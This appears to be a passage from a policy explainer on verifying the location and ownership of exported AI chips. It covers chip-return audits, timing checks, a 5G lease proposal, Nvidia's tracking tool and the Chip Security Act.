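A few successful returns do not rule out missing chips, though. If 37% of a customer's chips are missing, there is still a 10% chance that all five requests succeed. After 45 successes, BIS could say with 95% confidence only that less than about 6.4% of the chips are missing.

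Honest owners will also miss some deadlines. If they fail to return 1% of requested chips on time (an invented rate), the chance of at least one failure is about 5% with five requests and 36% with 45. At least one failure in five requests is about 18 times as likely from a customer that has lost 37% of its chips as from an honest one, so it is strong evidence of a loss that large. At least one failure in 45 requests is much weaker evidence of a 5% loss, because it is only about 2.5 times as likely from a customer with that loss. BIS should count the failures and follow them up with a visit instead of treating a single late chip as proof.

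The burden on owners seems modest. A study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, cited by Avellar and Grunewald, found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year anyway. BIS could also lend the owner a spare while it examines the requested chip. The cost to the government may be higher, because each embassy would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a false serial number or a replica. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

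BIS would first need a chip registry, a central record of serial numbers and their current owners. It already requires some foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year in exchange for easier access to chips, but most owners do not have to do this. Ideally, the registry would include resales between foreign companies, which would require other governments to cooperate. A registry would also help investigators trace a chip back to its last declared owner. If the GB300 rack in the Shanghai loan documents had been registered, BIS could have looked up that owner without relying on Gigabyte to name the buyer.

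### Timing a chip's reply

A chip's location can also be checked from a distance. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a message over the internet, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × reply time / 2.

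A reply within 1 millisecond means the chip is within about 100 kilometres of the server. The chip is probably closer, because producing the reply also takes time and cables rarely run straight.

The reply time gives only a maximum distance to the chip, so officials can rule out locations further away, as Grunewald explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A slow reply could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network. The required reply time depends on which locations officials need to rule out. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a Singapore server in less than 26 milliseconds. Southern China is only about 800 kilometres from Bangkok, so a Bangkok server would need a limit of about 8 milliseconds.

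Researchers have demonstrated a simple version of location verification on H100s. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chips' built-in software would cost under $1 million and that the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the top of that range is less than 0.01% of what Nvidia earned from data centre processors in fiscal 2026. IAPS's earlier *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Grunewald works at IAPS, a think tank, so these estimates are not fully independent.

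CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, also favoured timing in its own comparison. It found timing more cost-effective than physical inspections and concluded that the best system would probably combine timing with a small number of inspections.

The main gap is that chips in transit or storage do not respond to the check. Even if all of Megaspeed's chips had supported it, the 50,000 that Nvidia did not find could have failed to respond whether they were in a Malaysian warehouse or on a ship to China. A lack of response becomes more suspicious as the months pass, but by then the chips may have been moved long before. To follow chips in transit, American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments that they considered at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export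 Control* (2025). This can catch a particular group of smugglers but is hardly practical for every server.

Determined opponents can also falsify signals, and someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes recognising a chip by small differences in its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small tests. An imperfect check can still be useful. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that an early signal of suspicious activity would let BIS act sooner and choose its targets better.

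### Authorization over 5G

Internet replies vary in speed because they pass through the server's software and a changing series of network devices. The time limit has to be long enough to accept slow replies from chips that are in the right place, but each extra millisecond lets a chip pass the check from about 100 kilometres further away.

*5G CATS*, a November 2026 proposal from engineers at Texas A&M University, would put a 5G radio inside the chip's package to reduce this variation. A licensed phone company, not the chip's owner, would run a private 5G cell at each approved site. Each time the chip passed the timing test, it would receive a "lease", a permission to compute for a short period. It would stop computing if the lease ran out, so the system would enforce the chip's location as well as check it.

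The engineers simulated 20,000 checks. The fastest honest reply took 3.11 milliseconds, and they set the limit at 5.72 so that it would reject one honest reply in a thousand. The slack between the two times corresponds to

(5.72 − 3.11) / 2 × 200 ≈ 260 km.

With ordinary 5G the same calculation gives about 3,900 kilometres, which would be useless in Southeast Asia. When the simulated signal had to travel an extra 300 kilometres each way, the new system rejected every reply.

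An earlier design permanently erased a chip's key after one failed check. In the simulated checks, that rule disabled 11 of 20 compliant chips within 1,000 rounds. With leases, no compliant chip stopped for more than one round. The lease system would flag a chip for investigation only if it failed at least nine of its last 1,000 checks.

No one has tried any of this on real hardware. The simulation had one chip in each cell and no other traffic, while a real cell might serve thousands of chips. It also left out the phone company's confirmation of which cell a chip is using. The system needs a new chip package, so it could not help find the chips Nvidia has already sold.

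### Who is using the chips

A server in Johor passes every location check even if a Chinese company rents all of it or secretly owns it. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published in Tech Policy Press, uses this as an argument against tracking. A chip in Singapore would have the same coordinates whether it served an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

Stronger checks on buyers address part of the problem. Sellers already collect a customer's name, address and financial statements. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose that sellers also identify the ultimate owners, directors and main shareholders, and screen them with commercial databases that trace corporate links. They rate this "medium" because a sophisticated buyer can hide behind owners who are missing from the database. This check might have raised questions about Swiftdata, which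 was only weeks old when it bought Megaspeed, but sellers would have had to repeat it after the sale. An independent auditor could confirm that sellers had made the checks, and compare their reports with shipment records to find customers they had left out.

Auditors could use a cloud company's billing records and usage logs to calculate how much computing power each customer uses. They would multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the time they ran and the share of that speed the customer used. The result measures total work, whereas the November 2026 BIS rule limits how much computing power is available at any one time. A customer could stay under that limit and still do a large amount of work by running its chips for longer. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which a company renting 757 H100s, just under the BIS threshold, could complete in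 about 154 days. An audit of total use would show this, but the customer could hide it by splitting the work between providers, unless those providers shared their records.

### Nvidia's tracking tool

Nvidia has built a version of the timing check. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes it as optional software that estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The company planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips and was looking at ways to support older models. The software is part of Fleet Intelligence, a tool that data centre operators install to monitor the condition and inventory of their chips.

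On 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang's interview with House committees, Nvidia said it would make the tool compulsory for some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI. The tool will verify which chips these companies have and where the chips are, for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool covered more than 100,000 chips at the time; by comparison, Megaspeed alone reportedly imported 136,000. Nvidia also said it would continue to check customers' sites after delivery, The Korea Times reports.

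The promise is useful mainly because it makes the tool a condition of supply. *5G CATS* points out that an operator who installs such software can also disable or remove it. While the tool was optional, its absence meant very little. If a customer has agreed to run it and 10,000 chips stop reporting, Nvidia has a reason to visit. But the requirement does not cover every buyer, and an ordinary company with its own data centre may fall outside it. Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, as it did at Megaspeed, so the audits will be more useful if Commerce sees the raw records and not just a summary.

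### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require such checks by law. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, sponsor the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification for advanced chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, and Commerce would study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*.

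The Senate added the bill to its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, the last legislator whose approval was needed, agreed to include it in the final text, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Congress had not passed the defence bill by 5 December, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

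The bill's effect would depend on which checks Commerce accepts. It allows site inspections, sworn statements from companies or signals from the chips, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report. A sworn statement from the buyer would add little in a case like Super Micro's, in which the conspirators allegedly produced false leases. The requirement applies before a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Chips already abroad would therefore seem to escape it until someone moves or resells them, and smugglers would not volunteer for a check then.

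The industry disputed that the technology was ready. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence for some customers supports Foster on basic feasibility, but it does not show that the software can withstand an owner who wants to deceive it.

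### Objections to tracking

Opponents worry that attackers or the American government could gain access through a chip that reports to an outside server. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible "backdoors", which Nvidia denies having built. Supporters reply that a timing check needs only a signed message and a clock. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill forbids backdoors and kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. But the passage it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, which would not stop a company from adding one voluntarily.

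How much a location check reveals about a customer depends on the method. A timing check reveals a chip's identity and rough distance, while a tool that also monitors performance could show how busy the customer is. Security specialists cited by TRT World say that location checks can preserve customers' confidentiality. Some data centres keep their systems off the internet, and the Action Fund notes that these could use periodic site audits. But an auditor may see more than a timing check would reveal, so customers concerned about confidentiality might not prefer an audit.

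CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether such measures would preserve or erode global trust in American technology. Buyers who fear surveillance could turn to Huawei, although its limited production makes that difficult for now. The concern is more immediate for legal sales to China, where officials had already raised security objections to the H20. Elsewhere, tracking could reduce the burden on honest customers if BIS accepted the results in place of some visits and paperwork. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that the bill limits the burden by letting companies choose between physical and software checks. This also allows a company to pick whichever check it can pass more easily.

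The Act would let officials learn where a diverted chip is but not switch it off. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. That would make stolen chips much less useful, but it would require something close to the kill switch that supporters of the current bill say they do not want.
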